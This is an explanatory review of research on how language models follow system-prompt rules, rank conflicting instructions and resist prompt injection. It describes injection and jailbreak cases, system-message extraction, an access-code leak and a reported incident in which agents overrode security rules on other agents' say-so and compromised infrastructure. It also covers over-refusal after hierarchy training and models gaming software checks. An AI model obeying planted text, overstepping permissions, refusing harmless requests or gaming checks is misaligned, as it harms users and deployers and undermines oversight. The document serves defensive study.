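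Pooled averages can mislead for a related reason. When given eight rules, the 15 models followed 41% of them on average. If each rule had an independent 41% chance of being followed, fewer than 1 in 1,000 replies would follow all eight, but 5.7% did. The average combines results from strong and weak models and from easy and hard rules, and strong models given easy rules probably produced most of the perfect replies.

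GPT-5.5, the strongest model in Vasileva's test, gave perfect replies less than half the time once it had seven rules to follow, and 12 of the 15 models fell below half at three or fewer. These thresholds are much lower than Eliav's because many of the rules are puzzles, such as writing a palindromic sentence. With each added rule, compliance with rules about structure, such as an exact paragraph count, fell about twice as much as compliance with rules about words. Asking the models to plan first made no difference. Having them check and revise their replies, or generating five replies and keeping any that passed, raised the threshold by only one or two rules.

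Models seem to follow rules more reliably when each rule applies to a definite part of the text. In *LIFT*, Goldstein, Belfer and colleagues (2026) had 17 models draft documents under rules that applied either to one section or to the whole text. GPT-5.5 scored 0.96 out of 1 with section rules and 0.71 with whole-text rules. Claude Fable 5 scored 0.88 and 0.65. No model exceeded 0.85 on any set of whole-text tasks, although these contained far fewer rules. The two kinds of task differ in other ways, so the gap only roughly measures the effect of tying rules to sections.

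How often rules apply also affects how many a model can follow. Kutomanov (2026), in *Instruction Capacity*, asked GPT-4o mini to apply lists of word substitutions to meaningless text. The model could handle 37 or 38 substitution rules with 95% of replacements correct, but only 18 or 19 when every word needed replacing. A rule about the tone of every sentence therefore probably uses more of a model's capacity to follow rules than one about the sign-off.

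Most of these tests use artificial rules, but realistic ones are not obviously easier. Kutomanov reviews AgentIF, a 2025 benchmark built from the system prompts of real applications. The best model fully followed fewer than 30% of the prompts, and conditional rules ("if this, then that") were among the hardest. *SafePyramid* (2026) also found that models scored lower when the written policy they had to apply contained exceptions and conditions. The best model, GPT-5.5, averaged 54.2% on the main measure.

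Extra rules can also make a model worse at the task itself. *Compliance, Capability, and Conflict* (2026) tested 16 models that accept images as well as text, and adding a system message lowered the accuracy of every one. Claude Opus 4.7's accuracy fell from 83.1 to 52.4. A deployer that checks only whether replies obey the rules would miss the drop in accuracy.

### Long conversations

A short list of rules can lose its effect as a conversation goes on. The most direct evidence comes from SEQUOR, a 2026 benchmark that Kutomanov also reviews. It takes requirements on style, language and format from real conversations and tests whether a model keeps meeting them over 50 turns. Between the first turn and the last, accuracy fell by more than 11% with a single requirement and by more than 38% with several at once.

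SEQUOR uses a second model to judge compliance, so these results may overstate it. In 2025, Harada and colleagues gave models ten instructions at once. A judge model passed 66% of the replies, but software that checked each instruction passed only 21%.

Replacing a requirement in the middle of a SEQUOR conversation restored accuracy to its initial level, but accuracy then fell faster than before. The age of an instruction therefore seems to matter, not just the total amount of text. An older benchmark, MMMT-IF, also suggests this. In conversations of up to 20 turns, repeating all the requirements at the end of the prompt raised the share that models met by 22 percentage points. The firm's software could likewise repeat the rules before each reply, though this would use more tokens. The gain might be smaller for the firm, because a system prompt keeps its requirements in one place, whereas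 MMMT-IF scatters them through the conversation.

A model's own earlier replies can also make it less reliable. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban and Hayashi (2025) split 600 complete instructions into pieces and had a simulated user reveal at most one piece per turn. For instance, a word problem might begin with only the question, and the numbers would follow in later messages. On average, the 15 models performed 39% worse than when they received the whole instruction at once. When they received the same pieces together in a single list, they kept 95% of their original performance, so splitting the instructions had lost little information.

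Laban and Hayashi ran every conversation ten times so they could measure ability separately from consistency. A model's score in its best runs (the 90th percentile) fell by only 16%, but the gap between its best and worst runs more than doubled. The models could usually still do the task, but their success on any given attempt had come to depend largely on chance.

They traced much of this to premature answers. A model that has only part of the request often fills in the rest with assumptions and offers a full solution. That solution stays in the prompt, so the model generates its next reply partly from its own wrong guess. Turning off random sampling did not solve the problem. Repeating all the user's earlier messages at every turn raised GPT-4o's average from 59% to 65%, and repeating them once at the end raised it to 77%. With the complete instruction, the average was 93%. The wrong guesses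 were still in the prompt in both repetition tests, which may be why repetition recovered only part of the loss.

These conversations were too short for length to be the main problem. In a separate experiment, Eliav hid facts in documents of increasing length and found that all five models retrieved them almost perfectly up to about 64,000 tokens. Accuracy then declined, and at 512,000 tokens Claude Sonnet 5 retrieved between 67% and 87% of the facts, depending on how the document was formatted.

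Laban and Hayashi studied requests that users complete over several messages, whereas a system prompt is complete from the start. Their result still applies to the firm, because its employees will, for example, ask for a draft reply to a supplier and mention the new delivery date two messages later.

Researchers disagree somewhat about the cause. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, attribute the decline to miscommunication between user and model about what the user wants, whereas Laban and Hayashi describe the models as unreliable. On both accounts, the models have not lost much ability. Training can remove most of the gap, at least in small models. Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026), in *Found in Conversation*, trained models with 3 to 14 billion weights to respond to a request made gradually as they would to a complete one,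 and the models recovered 92–100% of their single-turn performance. Frontier models still had the gap when that paper appeared in May 2026.

### Habits from training

Some rules fail even in short prompts and on the first turn. After a model learns to continue text, its provider trains it further to be helpful, articulate and accommodating. A system prompt that asks for different behavior works against that training.

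Nepal, Soh and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked*, examined what happened in a real deployment. A GPT-4o agent had guided young adults through four sessions of reflection on their careers as part of a randomised trial. Nepal and colleagues compared its replies with its system prompt, using language models to label the transcripts after testing them against human coders. In the trial's second and larger study, the results were as follows:

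| Instruction in the prompt | What the agent did |
|---|---|
| keep replies to one or two sentences | 72% of replies complied |
| do not be overly agreeable or validate everything automatically | it praised or reassured the user in 51.7% of its turns |
| ask gently challenging follow-up questions, among other kinds | it challenged the user in 1.2% of its turns |

More than half of the participants finished all four sessions without the agent ever challenging them. The agent had challenged users about as rarely in the first study, where the prompt did not mention challenges, so the instruction appears to have had no effect.

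The figures for praise and challenge depend on definitions. The count of praise includes openers as brief as "Great", and without them it drops to roughly a third of turns. A challenge counted only if the agent raised a doubt the user had not mentioned, which may be stricter than the prompt's writers intended. Human coders also agreed least on this category. Even so, a challenge rate of one turn in 80 is hard to reconcile with any reading of the instruction.

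A reader can see that a five-sentence reply breaks a length limit, but can't tell from any single reply that a model is failing to challenge users when it should. Deployers would have to check many transcripts to find out, and few publish evidence that they do. Neumann, Pi and Singh (2026) observe in *Who Controls the Conversation?* that model developers rarely report systematic evaluations of their system prompts.

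The harm an agent does doesn't always come from breaking its rules. People who talked to the agent ended the trial somewhat less committed to their career plans than people who answered similar questions on a form. Nepal and colleagues found no link between this lower commitment and the agent's excess praise. The participants with the most doubts were the ones the agent had most often pressed to make a decision, which the activities were designed to elicit. This is a correlation, and hesitant people may have led the agent to press them more often.

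### Turning up the strength of a prompt

If a prompt fails to override a habit, the model may have ignored it, or the prompt may have pushed in the right direction but too weakly. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Steer Model beyond Assistant*, developed a method that helps to distinguish these cases. At each step, a language model gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit, and converts the scores into probabilities. Dong and colleagues run the model twice on the same conversation, once with the deployer's system prompt and once with a default such as "You are a helpful assistant". They then compute

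z = z_target + α × (z_target − z_default)

where z_target and z_default are the two sets of scores, and generate the next token from z. The difference in brackets is what the deployer's prompt has changed. The number α, which they call system prompt strength, sets how much to exaggerate that change. At α = 0 the model behaves as usual.

For example, suppose a medical assistant receives a question about quantum mechanics and can begin its reply only with a refusal or an answer.

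1. Under the default prompt, a refusal has a probability of 10%, or odds of 1 to 9.
2. The deployer's prompt, which forbids off-topic answers, raises this to 40%, or odds of 2 to 3. It has multiplied the odds by six.
3. Setting α = 1 multiplies them by six again, to 4 to 1, or 80%.
4. Setting α = 2 gives odds of 24 to 1, or 96%.

Dong and colleagues used greedy decoding, so in this example the model would answer the question every time at α = 0 and refuse every time at α = 1. The original prompt changed the scores considerably even at α = 0, but not enough to change the reply. If it had not changed the scores at all, raising α would have had no effect.

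They tested five open models with 7 to 32 billion weights. On IFEval, a benchmark of instructions that software can check, amplification at α = 1 raised Llama-3.1-8B's strict accuracy by 8.5 points, from 71.8% to 80.3%. The other four models gained between 1 and 2.5 points. At α = 2, every model did worse than at α = 1, and four did worse than with no amplification. Formatting rules don't conflict with being helpful, so the prompt without amplification had already achieved most of what it could.

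Refusing off-topic requests does conflict with being helpful, and there the gains were much larger. These are the results for Llama-3.1-8B when its prompt restricted it to one subject:

| Setting | Accepted requests on its subject | Refused off-topic requests |
|---|---|---|
| prompt alone | 98.9% | 17.9% |
| amplified against the ordinary default, α = 2 | 43.9% | 80.7% |
| amplified against a prompt for an "overly helpful" assistant, α = 3 | 96.2% | 62.8% |

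The 45-point gain that Dong and colleagues report comes from the last row. The middle row shows the risk of amplifying every difference between the prompt and the default, as the model then refused most of the questions it was supposed to answer. The better contrast did not work well for every model. With it, Qwen-2.5-7B refused off-topic questions less often and accepted legitimate ones more often.

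Qwen-2.5-14B solved 91% of school mathematics problems when its prompt told it to play a weak student, almost the same as when it played a strong one (92.5%). At α = 2, the weak student's score fell to 11%, so the model had processed the instruction even though its score had barely changed before. But the strong student's score also fell, to 75.5%.

Wording alone may therefore leave a good deal of control unused, mainly where a rule opposes the model's training. All five models are small by current standards, so the effect may differ in size in the models that most companies rent. Some evidence from larger models suggests that a detailed prompt helps but doesn't fully override a habit. *Chunky Post-Training* (2026) searched for unwanted behaviors that Claude models had picked up from their later training data. Adding Anthropic's published system prompts greatly reduced these behaviors but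 didn't eliminate them.

Whether a ban works depends heavily on what it forbids. In Vasileva's tests, a rule against using a particular word held 98% of the time on its own and 90% on average across prompts of all lengths. Llama-3.1-8B broke its ban on off-topic answers about four times in five. The firm's ban on forwarding mail outside the company is as easy to check as a banned word, but it may require the assistant to refuse a reasonable-sounding request from an employee. Tests on banned words are therefore a poor guide to how well the mail ban will hold.

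### Prompting compared with steering and fine-tuning

System prompt strength resembles activation steering in that both methods add a difference between two behaviors. Steering adds it as a vector inside the model. Prompt strength uses the difference between the final scores that two pieces of text produce, so nobody has to search the model's internals for a suitable vector. Dong and colleagues argue from earlier research that steering is still experimental, needs access that few deployers have, and often generalizes poorly. Their own experiments compare only prompts of different strengths. Their method also needs special access, because it uses the scores for the whole vocabulary at every step, and it roughly doubles the computation.

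Mu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *A Closer Look at System Prompt Robustness*, fine-tuned models on examples built from system prompts that people had written for OpenAI's GPT Store and Hugging Face's HuggingChat. This considerably improved how well the models followed their system prompts, as did classifier-free guidance, which amplifies a prompt's effect on the output. Neither method was enough to guarantee compliance, and newer reasoning models showed only uneven improvement.

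How well fine-tuning works depends on what the training rewards. Goldstein and colleagues compared two training sets for following instructions. One rewarded models only for following rules that software can check, such as including required words. It barely improved their scores on LIFT's document tasks and often taught them to satisfy the checks in ways that made them do the task worse. The other also rewarded the content of each section and caused this problem much less often.

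Fine-tuning is also slow, because each new set of rules needs its own examples and training run, whereas the firm can edit its prompt in minutes. The training can damage the model's other abilities too.

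## How models are trained to rank conflicting instructions

Training a model on each deployer's own rules is slow, but a provider can train every model it offers to follow the instruction from the more trusted source when two instructions conflict. Researchers call this general rule an instruction hierarchy. When the firm, an employee and a stranger ask the email assistant for incompatible things, the hierarchy determines whose instruction the assistant follows, but the firm still has to specify what it wants.

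### The order that providers publish

OpenAI trains its models to rank instructions in the order system, developer, user, tool, according to its *Improving instruction hierarchy in frontier LLMs* (2026). If a firm's developer message bans forwarding mail outside the firm and an employee asks the assistant to do so, the assistant should follow the ban. If the employee asks for answers in Spanish, the assistant should comply, because the request doesn't conflict with the developer message.

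OpenAI's October 2025 Model Spec distinguishes more levels. Root rules rank above system messages, and even OpenAI's own system messages cannot override them. Guidelines rank below users' instructions, and context alone can override them. For example, a user who asks the model to talk like a realistic pirate implicitly lifts the default against swearing. Tool results, the model's earlier messages and quoted text have no authority. When two instructions of the same rank conflict, the model should follow the later one.

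Having the lowest rank is not quite the same as having no authority. Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, the OpenAI paper on the training method, define the ranking as a procedure. It starts with B₀, the set of all possible replies, and goes through the roles from the top. If the instructions of role i allow the set of replies Cᵢ, then

Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ ∩ Cᵢ if some reply belongs to both sets, and Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ otherwise

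Each role narrows the options left by the roles above it, unless that would leave none. Suppose a stranger's email asks the assistant to add a meeting to the employee's calendar. Nobody has forbidden this, so the assistant should do it under this formula, but not under the Model Spec, which gives the email no authority. *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks* (Kariyappa and Suh, 2026) avoids the problem by also counting an action as a conflict if it goes beyond what the more trusted parties have authorised.

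Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, divides authority in a broadly similar way. Neumann and colleagues cite both companies as examples of providers that set baseline rules neither developers nor users can override. Developers can specialise a model within those rules, and users' lasting preferences rank lowest.

### The first training method

The idea of training a model to rank instructions goes back to *The Instruction Hierarchy* (Wallace, Xiao and colleagues, 2024), also from OpenAI. The paper compared the language models of the time to a computer that runs every program with full privileges.

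Wallace and colleagues call a lower-ranked instruction aligned if it fits the higher-ranked ones and misaligned if it doesn't. If a developer has set up a car sales bot, a user's request for Spanish is aligned, and an order to become a gardening helper is misaligned. They produced training examples for both:

- For aligned instructions, they split a request such as "write a 20 line poem in spanish" into pieces and spread the pieces over several roles. They trained the model to reply as if it had received the whole request in one place.
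- For misaligned instructions, they trained the model to reply as if the lower-ranked instruction were not there, or to refuse if it could not otherwise proceed.

They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on these examples. Resistance to attempts to extract the system message improved by 63%. Resistance to jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's safety training, improved by more than 30%, even though the training data contained no jailbreaks. Describing the hierarchy in a system message worked much less well than training. But the trained model refused some harmless messages more often, such as ordinary questions about its system message and innocent requests worded like attacks.

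Wallace and colleagues simplified the problem for web pages and tool results by treating every instruction in them as misaligned. They note that doing the same for users' messages would also have blocked attacks, but would have greatly damaged the model's ability to follow instructions.

### How IH-Challenge works

In March 2026 OpenAI released IH-Challenge, a set of tasks for reinforcement learning. The training has four steps:

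1. A language model writes a task, consisting of a rule in a trusted role (for example, "Only answer 'Yes' or 'No'"), a blank for a message from a less trusted role, and a short script that checks whether a reply keeps the rule. Sample replies that should pass or fail are used to test the script.
2. An attacker model without safety guardrails fills the blank with a message meant to get the rule broken. It tries each draft on the current version of the model in training, receives the script's verdict and revises the draft, up to a fixed number of tries.
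3. The model in training generates several replies to the finished conversation.
4. The script scores each reply, and the training software adjusts the weights to make successful replies more probable.

The attacker's own weights never change, but its messages get harder because it tests them on an improving opponent.

OpenAI designed the tasks to avoid three pitfalls. One is that a model can break a rule because the rule is hard to follow, for example by miscounting words, rather than because it misjudged whose instruction should prevail. Guo and colleagues therefore use rules that are easy to follow, such as including a certain word, and that an attacker cannot make hard.

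Many conflicts are subtle, so a second model that decides which replies to reward may judge them wrongly, and the model in training can learn to exploit its mistakes. A script avoids this problem by scoring replies only on the higher-ranked rule. That rule is fixed before the attacker writes anything, so no attack can change what counts as a correct reply. However, the tasks then exclude every conflict that takes judgement to resolve. Model judges are also hard to avoid in testing. *IH-Benchmark* (2026) uses fixed checks where it can but has GPT-5.6 Terra judge unclear cases.

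The last pitfall is that a model could earn the reward by refusing every request. It would never reveal a secret PIN, but it would also learn nothing about which instructions rank higher. Some tasks therefore contain harmless requests that look forbidden, such as a question about a password that is not confidential according to the system message. The model fails these tasks if it refuses. When Guo and colleagues left them out, the model's average robustness rose from 0.941 to 0.957, but its score for answering harmless requests fell from 0.950 to 0.831, and its helpfulness in safety-related conversations fell from 0.773 to 0.613.

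### What the training gained and cost

OpenAI applied the method to GPT-5 Mini and compared the result, an internal model, with the original:

| Test | GPT-5 Mini | After training |
|---|---|---|
| TensorTrust (attacks from an online game), developer against user | 0.76 | 0.91 |
| conversations with system–user conflicts | 0.84 | 0.95 |
| conversations with developer–user conflicts | 0.83 | 0.95 |
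| conversations with system–developer conflicts | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| graduate-level science questions | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| win rate against o1, an older OpenAI model | 0.71 | 0.66 |
| user preference score | 0.46 | 0.40 |

The gains on the conversations matter most, because the conversations include conflicts that a script could not grade and that did not appear in training. The model did not improve on conflicts between the provider and the developer, and it still gets about one in seven of them wrong.

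The last two rows show declines after the training. The win rate comes from questions that resemble real ChatGPT use, and the preference score measures style. OpenAI published both under the heading "No capability regressions", whereas Guo and colleagues call them slight regressions. A deployer whose product processes text from strangers would probably accept losing one more comparison in twenty, but a company that uses the model only to draft its own advertisements gains little from the training.

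The trained model also resisted 100% of the attacks in OpenAI's internal static test of prompt injection, up from 44%. People who could adjust their attacks succeeded more often. Guo and colleagues paid 127 workers to make the models break rules from IH-Challenge, usually with a $510 bounty for the successful attackers to share. The workers succeeded on 36.2% of tasks with GPT-5 Mini and 11.7% with the trained version, although they made more attempts per task against the trained version. When Guo and colleagues trained an attacker model against the finished version, the attacker's success rate kept rising as it trained.

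The range of conflicts in the training data also matters. In *Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts*, Chen, Kariyappa and colleagues (2026) distinguish goals, such as summarising a paper, from constraints, such as using exactly three bullet points. They found that neither IH-Challenge nor a similar dataset from NVIDIA contains conflicts between two goals, so they built 9,544 examples in which two instructions each ask the model to process the other. For example, the system message might ask the model to wrap the user's message in tags, while the user's message asks it to swap the upper and lower case of the system message. A correct reply wraps the user's instruction in tags without carrying it out.

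Such requests hardly ever occur in practice, but training on them helped with realistic conflicts in four benchmarks. Chen and colleagues measured

conflict resistance = performance with a conflict / performance without one

and it rose by 34 percentage points for Qwen3.5-9B and by 19 for Gemma4-12B. Average performance on tasks without conflicts changed by less than two points. Both models are small, and Chen and colleagues did not test attacks adapted to the trained versions.

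### Simple conflicts and long rankings

Other studies found that models fail to rank instructions correctly even when nobody attacks them. *Control Illusion* (Geng, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested six models from 2024 on pairs of contradictory rules, such as a system message requiring at least ten sentences and a user message requiring fewer than five. The models followed a rule 75–91% of the time when it was given alone. When the rules conflicted, they followed only the system message's rule in between 9.6% (Qwen2.5-7B) and 45.8% (GPT-4o mini) of replies.

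When two conflicting rules were both in the user's message, with no ranking between them, all six models preferred lowercase to capitals and more than ten sentences to fewer than five. Geng and colleagues found that such preferences often persisted even when a rule in the system message required the opposite.

GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini did better than the other models, probably because OpenAI trained them to follow an instruction hierarchy. They seldom mentioned the conflict in their replies. The replies that did mention it almost never followed the user's instruction, but about half of them followed neither instruction.

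Some of the other failures are debatable, because a system message that merely asks for ten sentences could be a default that the deployer would let users change. When Geng and colleagues added that the model must always follow the rule, GPT-4o's result on short prompts rose from 47.0% to 63.8%. Newer models also appear to rank conflicting instructions much better. On a different test, GPT-5 Mini resolved 83% of developer–user conflicts correctly even before the extra training.

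Four roles may be too few for the products companies now build. In a group chat, administrators and ordinary members all write under the user label. In multi-model systems, the models send one another instructions. Chen and colleagues cite a 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents compromised parts of Hugging Face's infrastructure during an evaluation. Some agents had mistaken messages from other agents for permission to override their security rules.

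Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested finer rankings in *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* with ManyIH-Bench, a set of 853 tasks. Each ranked instruction has a numbered tag, with up to 12 ranks in one message, and the prompt includes a rule that lower numbers take priority. A reply passes only if it follows every instruction that should prevail, and in the programming tasks the code must also work. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored highest at 42.7%, followed by GPT-5.4 at 39.4% and Claude Opus 4.6 at 33.2%. All three models date from early 2026, so current models may do better.

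The tasks are difficult partly because they contain many instructions, and occasional failures compound. Half of the tasks have about 13 instructions that the model must follow, and a model that followed each one 93% of the time would pass only 39% of those tasks, even if it never misjudged a rank. To isolate the effect of ranking, Zhang and colleagues varied the ranks and conflicts in the programming tasks while keeping the number of instructions the model must follow the same. The harder ranking lowered accuracy by between 7 points (Qwen3.5-9B) and 24 points (Claude Sonnet 4.6) from the version with 6 ranks and no conflicts to the one with 12 ranks and up to 11 conflicts.

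More reasoning helped some models. GPT-5.4's accuracy on the programming tasks rose from 15.5% without reasoning to 60.9% at its high reasoning setting. But the models were sensitive to details that should not matter. When Zhang and colleagues changed the numbers in a second tagging format by up to three while keeping their order, at least 8% of results flipped between pass and fail in five of six models.

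ManyIH-Bench requires models to work out the ranking from numbers in the text, whereas OpenAI's training teaches a model in advance which role labels to trust. GPT-5 scored above 99% on some two-level tests, but a good score on those tests does not carry over to longer rankings.

### Failing to notice, to rank or to act

Kariyappa and Suh distinguish three reasons a model may follow the wrong instruction. It may have overlooked an instruction, noticed both but ranked them wrongly, or ranked them correctly but failed to act on that ranking. The reply alone does not show which of these happened, so they used models whose written reasoning they could read. A second model compared that reasoning with the reply and identified the first step that failed.

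They also varied the distance between the conflicting instructions by inserting zero, four or eight harmless exchanges. Failures generally became more common as the distance grew, and their causes changed:

- Qwen3.6-35B-A3B mostly ranked formatting rules wrongly when nothing separated them. With more text in between, it increasingly overlooked the system message's rule.
- Gemma-4-31B-IT shifted towards overlooking rules too, but failed much less often.
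- Claude Sonnet 4.6 had a different problem with safety rules. Most of its failures came after it had ranked the instructions correctly.

In one such failure, the system message told the model not to reveal a secret access code. A user asked for the instructions in another form, and the model included the code in its reply even though it had reasoned that it must not.

These diagnoses depend on the model's written reasoning, which Kariyappa and Suh treat as evidence but not as a complete record of how the model reached its reply. They still help a provider choose a remedy, because practice in ranking instructions will not help a model that has lost track of the rule, and a longer memory will not help if the model retains the rule but breaks it.

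Another experiment suggests that a model can recognise a conflict and still handle it badly. The system message required English, and the user later asked for the previous reply in French. Gemma-4-31B-IT kept to English 61.7% of the time when one exchange separated the two instructions, and never when eight did. Yet when Kariyappa and Suh asked the same model whether the request conflicted with a higher-ranked instruction, it almost always answered correctly. Having models check their own drafts for such conflicts removed 81–99% of failures on formatting rules in three models, but was less effective against adaptive attacks.

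### What a ranking cannot settle

A hierarchy applies only once the model has decided that two instructions conflict. For example, a firm might forbid its assistant to send email outside the company, and an employee might then ask it to send an invoice to the firm's external accountants. The firm's instructions outrank the employee's, but the model still has to decide whether the ban covers the accountants.

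OpenAI instructs its models to respect the implied intent of a higher-ranked instruction as well as its wording. This is sensible, but the model has to guess the intent, and reasonable people would guess differently. For example, Wallace and colleagues count a question about fluid dynamics as misaligned when a user asks the car sales bot, although the bot's prompt doesn't forbid it. Another deployer might be happy for the bot to answer.

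IH-Challenge includes only conflicts that a script can grade, so it cannot teach such judgements directly. OpenAI has to rely on the model generalising from these simple conflicts. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) acknowledges that a model can give the right replies in training for unintended reasons and then behave differently in new situations.

Ranking also doesn't fully settle what the model should do when a trusted person asks it to follow an untrusted text. An employee might forward a supplier's email and ask the model to "do what this asks". Under the Model Spec, the email has no authority of its own, but the employee can delegate some to it. If the assistant fetched the email itself, Wallace and colleagues' early rule of ignoring every instruction from a tool would prevent it from doing what the employee asked.

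The delegation may also be implicit. Kariyappa and Suh give the example of an email from outside a company that asks when its next product will be released. The question is information to report if the user wants a summary of new mail, but a request to disclose the date if the user wants the assistant to reply. The system message forbids sharing project details with outsiders, so under the hierarchy the assistant should withhold the date. Without that rule, the assistant would have to work out whether the user meant to authorise the disclosure.

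When an employee asks an AI assistant to deal with a whole inbox, the request gives a little authority to everyone who has written to it, including a stranger who wants copies of invoices. The assistant then has to judge which requests the employee would have approved, and much of its evidence is text that the senders wrote.

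## Why models obey text planted by third parties

The stranger who wants copies of the firm's invoices has no authority over its email assistant, and a model trained on an instruction hierarchy should disregard the request. Models sometimes carry out such requests anyway. Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection because the attacker reaches the model only through text it later receives. In direct prompt injection, the attacker is the user, such as an employee who types a message designed to make the assistant ignore its ban on forwarding email outside the firm.

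Prompt injection is not quite the same as a jailbreak, which targets the model's safety training. A request for help making a weapon is objectionable whoever makes it, but a request to send invoices to an outside address would be proper if it came from the firm's bookkeeper. The model therefore has to assess the source of a request as well as its content, so training it to refuse harmful requests does little to stop injection. The categories overlap, and Ye and colleagues count a jailbreak as an injection when the user's message imitates a more trusted role.

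The term "prompt injection" dates from 2022, and Willison popularised it that September. Perez and Ribeiro (2022) soon studied the direct form in *Ignore Previous Prompt*. Greshake and colleagues (2023) described the indirect form in *Not what you've signed up for*, after companies began connecting models to web pages and mailboxes.

An injection can happen without an attacker. Zverev, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2024), in *Can LLMs Separate Instructions from Data?*, set up a small model, Phi-3-medium, as an email client and told it never to act on requests in emails. They then asked it to summarise a message in which a colleague called Daniel proposed a team event and asked for a prompt reply to confirm. Daniel was writing to the human recipient, but the model sent him the confirmation.

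### Why the remedy for SQL injection does not carry over

Prompt injection is named after SQL injection, an attack on databases that is nearly thirty years old. Programs use the language SQL to send commands to databases. Suppose a web page asks for a customer's name, and its program pastes whatever the visitor types into a command that looks up the customer. A visitor who types SQL instead of a name can turn the lookup into a different command, such as one that deletes the records.

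Programmers prevent this with parameterised queries, in which the program sends the command with a gap where the name belongs and sends the name separately. The command's function is already fixed, so the database can only compare the name with its records, whatever characters the name contains.

David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argues in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (2025) that comparing the two is dangerous because it leads developers to expect a fix as complete as parameterised queries, which eliminate SQL injection. He thinks it quite possible that nobody will ever find such a fix for prompt injection. A database handles commands and data differently, but in a language model, he writes, "there is only ever 'next token'". He prefers to call the model an "inherently confusable deputy". In computer security, a confused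 deputy is a privileged program that someone without its privileges tricks into acting for them. Developers can repair an ordinary confused deputy, but David C argues that they can only reduce the likelihood and impact of confusion in a language model.

In principle, a model can use the chat template to tell which role each passage belongs to. Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2026) explain in *Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs* that nobody can type a modern template's markers. If a stranger writes a marker's name in an email, the software converts it into several ordinary tokens. To find a passage's true role, the model need only look back to the last genuine marker and read the role label that follows it. They argue that even a two-layer transformer could do this.

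So the boundary is present in the input, which makes David C's "only next token" a little too strong, but nothing forces the model to use that boundary. A database engine cannot execute a parameter, whereas a language model processes the stranger's email through the same layers and weights as the firm's instructions. Training can make the model less likely to obey the email, but can't guarantee that it won't.

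The firm also cannot stop the email from influencing the output, because a summary has to depend on what it summarises. *Security–Fidelity Tradeoffs* (2026) distinguishes three things a model can do with a command it finds in data: execute it, process it as data, or ignore it. An assistant that summarises the stranger's message should report that the sender wants copies of invoices. Sending the copies would be a security failure. Leaving the request out of the summary would be a fidelity failure, because fidelity means processing untrusted content completely.

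### Measuring the separation

Zverev and colleagues proposed a way to measure how well a model separates instructions from data. Let g(s, d) be the distribution of a model's replies when it receives instructions s and data d, and let x be a probe, a short extra task. The separation score is the average of

D( g(s, x + d), g(s + x, d) )

where D measures how much two distributions differ. The first distribution has the probe among the data, where the model should only process it, and the second has it among the instructions, where the model should carry it out. A model that glued instructions and data together without distinguishing them would reply identically in both cases and score zero.

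Nobody can compute exactly how well a real model separates instructions from data, so researchers estimate it with probes whose answers are easy to spot. In one example, the instructions ask for the sentiment of a statement about a product launch, and the probe asks what a group of crows is called. If "murder" appears in the reply, the model has answered the probe. Among the probes that the model answers when they are in the instructions, the score is the share that it does not answer when they are in the data.

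They tested nine models on 9,160 such cases and tried several remedies. These are the averages for the seven open models:

| Method | Separation score | Probes answered when they were instructions |
|---|---|---|
| ordinary prompt | 37.5% | 67.8% |
| best of several hand-written templates | 52.6% | 62.3% |
| automatically optimised prompt | 44.7% | 69.9% |
| fine-tuning | 95.5% | 50.0% |

Fine-tuning made the models separate instructions from data, but it also made them worse at following real instructions. GPT-4 did better with a template that labelled which block contained the task and which the data. Its separation score rose from 20.8% to 95.3%, and it answered more of the probes it was supposed to answer. It still obeyed roughly 400 probes that it should have treated as data. Its score may also be too high, because GPT-4 had helped to write the test.

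Within a model family, more capable models tended to be worse at separating instructions from data. Zverev and colleagues suggest that weaker models struggle to do two tasks at once and so drop the planted one. If so, some models scored well because they were less capable.

The low scores with ordinary prompts should be discounted somewhat. The test put the data in the user's message, and providers train chat models to obey users, so it partly measured normal obedience. The models tested are also old now. Finally, a model that ignores the probe scores as well as one that processes it properly. *Security–Fidelity Tradeoffs* therefore uses probes that lead to different outputs depending on whether the model executes, processes or ignores them.

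### Building the distinction into the model

If a model's architecture has no boundary between instructions and other text, developers can add one. Before processing a token, a model looks up a vector that represents it, called an embedding. The word "send" normally has the same embedding in the firm's instructions as in a stranger's email, so the model must infer from context which of the two it is processing.

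*ASIDE* (Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes data from instructions by rotating the embeddings of data tokens by 90 degrees and leaving those of instruction tokens unchanged. The rotation turns each successive pair of numbers (a, b) in the embedding into (−b, a). The application decides which tokens count as data, so nothing a third party writes can undo the rotation. The model needs some further training to learn what the rotation means. The researchers used about 52,000 ordinary examples of instructions and inputs, with no attacks among them.

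In models with 7 to 13 billion weights, separation scores were 12 to 44 percentage points higher than in models that had the same training but marked the data only with special tokens and a written explanation. Most models' ability to follow instructions hardly changed. Planted instructions succeeded less often on average, but they still sometimes worked. In two of the 24 comparisons, both with Llama 2 models, they succeeded more often, by 2.5 and 4.9 percentage points.

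A further experiment shows that the rotation itself made the model less likely to obey planted text. When Zverev and colleagues left the planted text's embeddings unrotated and kept everything else the same, the model obeyed it almost twice as often. An earlier design, which adds a learned vector to the embeddings of data tokens instead of rotating them, made little difference in the same tests. With that design, the model's early layers distinguished instructions from data perfectly, but the distinction faded in later layers to about the level of an ordinary model.

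*ASIDE* tested single exchanges with one block of instructions and one of data. It leaves for later work the harder case of an agent that works through a mailbox over many rounds, with several roles and its own earlier output in the prompt. *Post-Training Large Language Models with LLMON* (2026) has a similar aim, but trains models to read the contents of marked data blocks without executing them. Like the rotation, this training makes it easier for a model to use information about where text came from, but the model can still make mistakes.

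### Role confusion

Ye and colleagues give the most detailed account of what goes wrong inside a model. They argue that models infer who wrote a passage mainly from how it sounds, and that the role label has little effect. Because of this error, which they call role confusion, models give text that imitates a trusted role the authority of that role.

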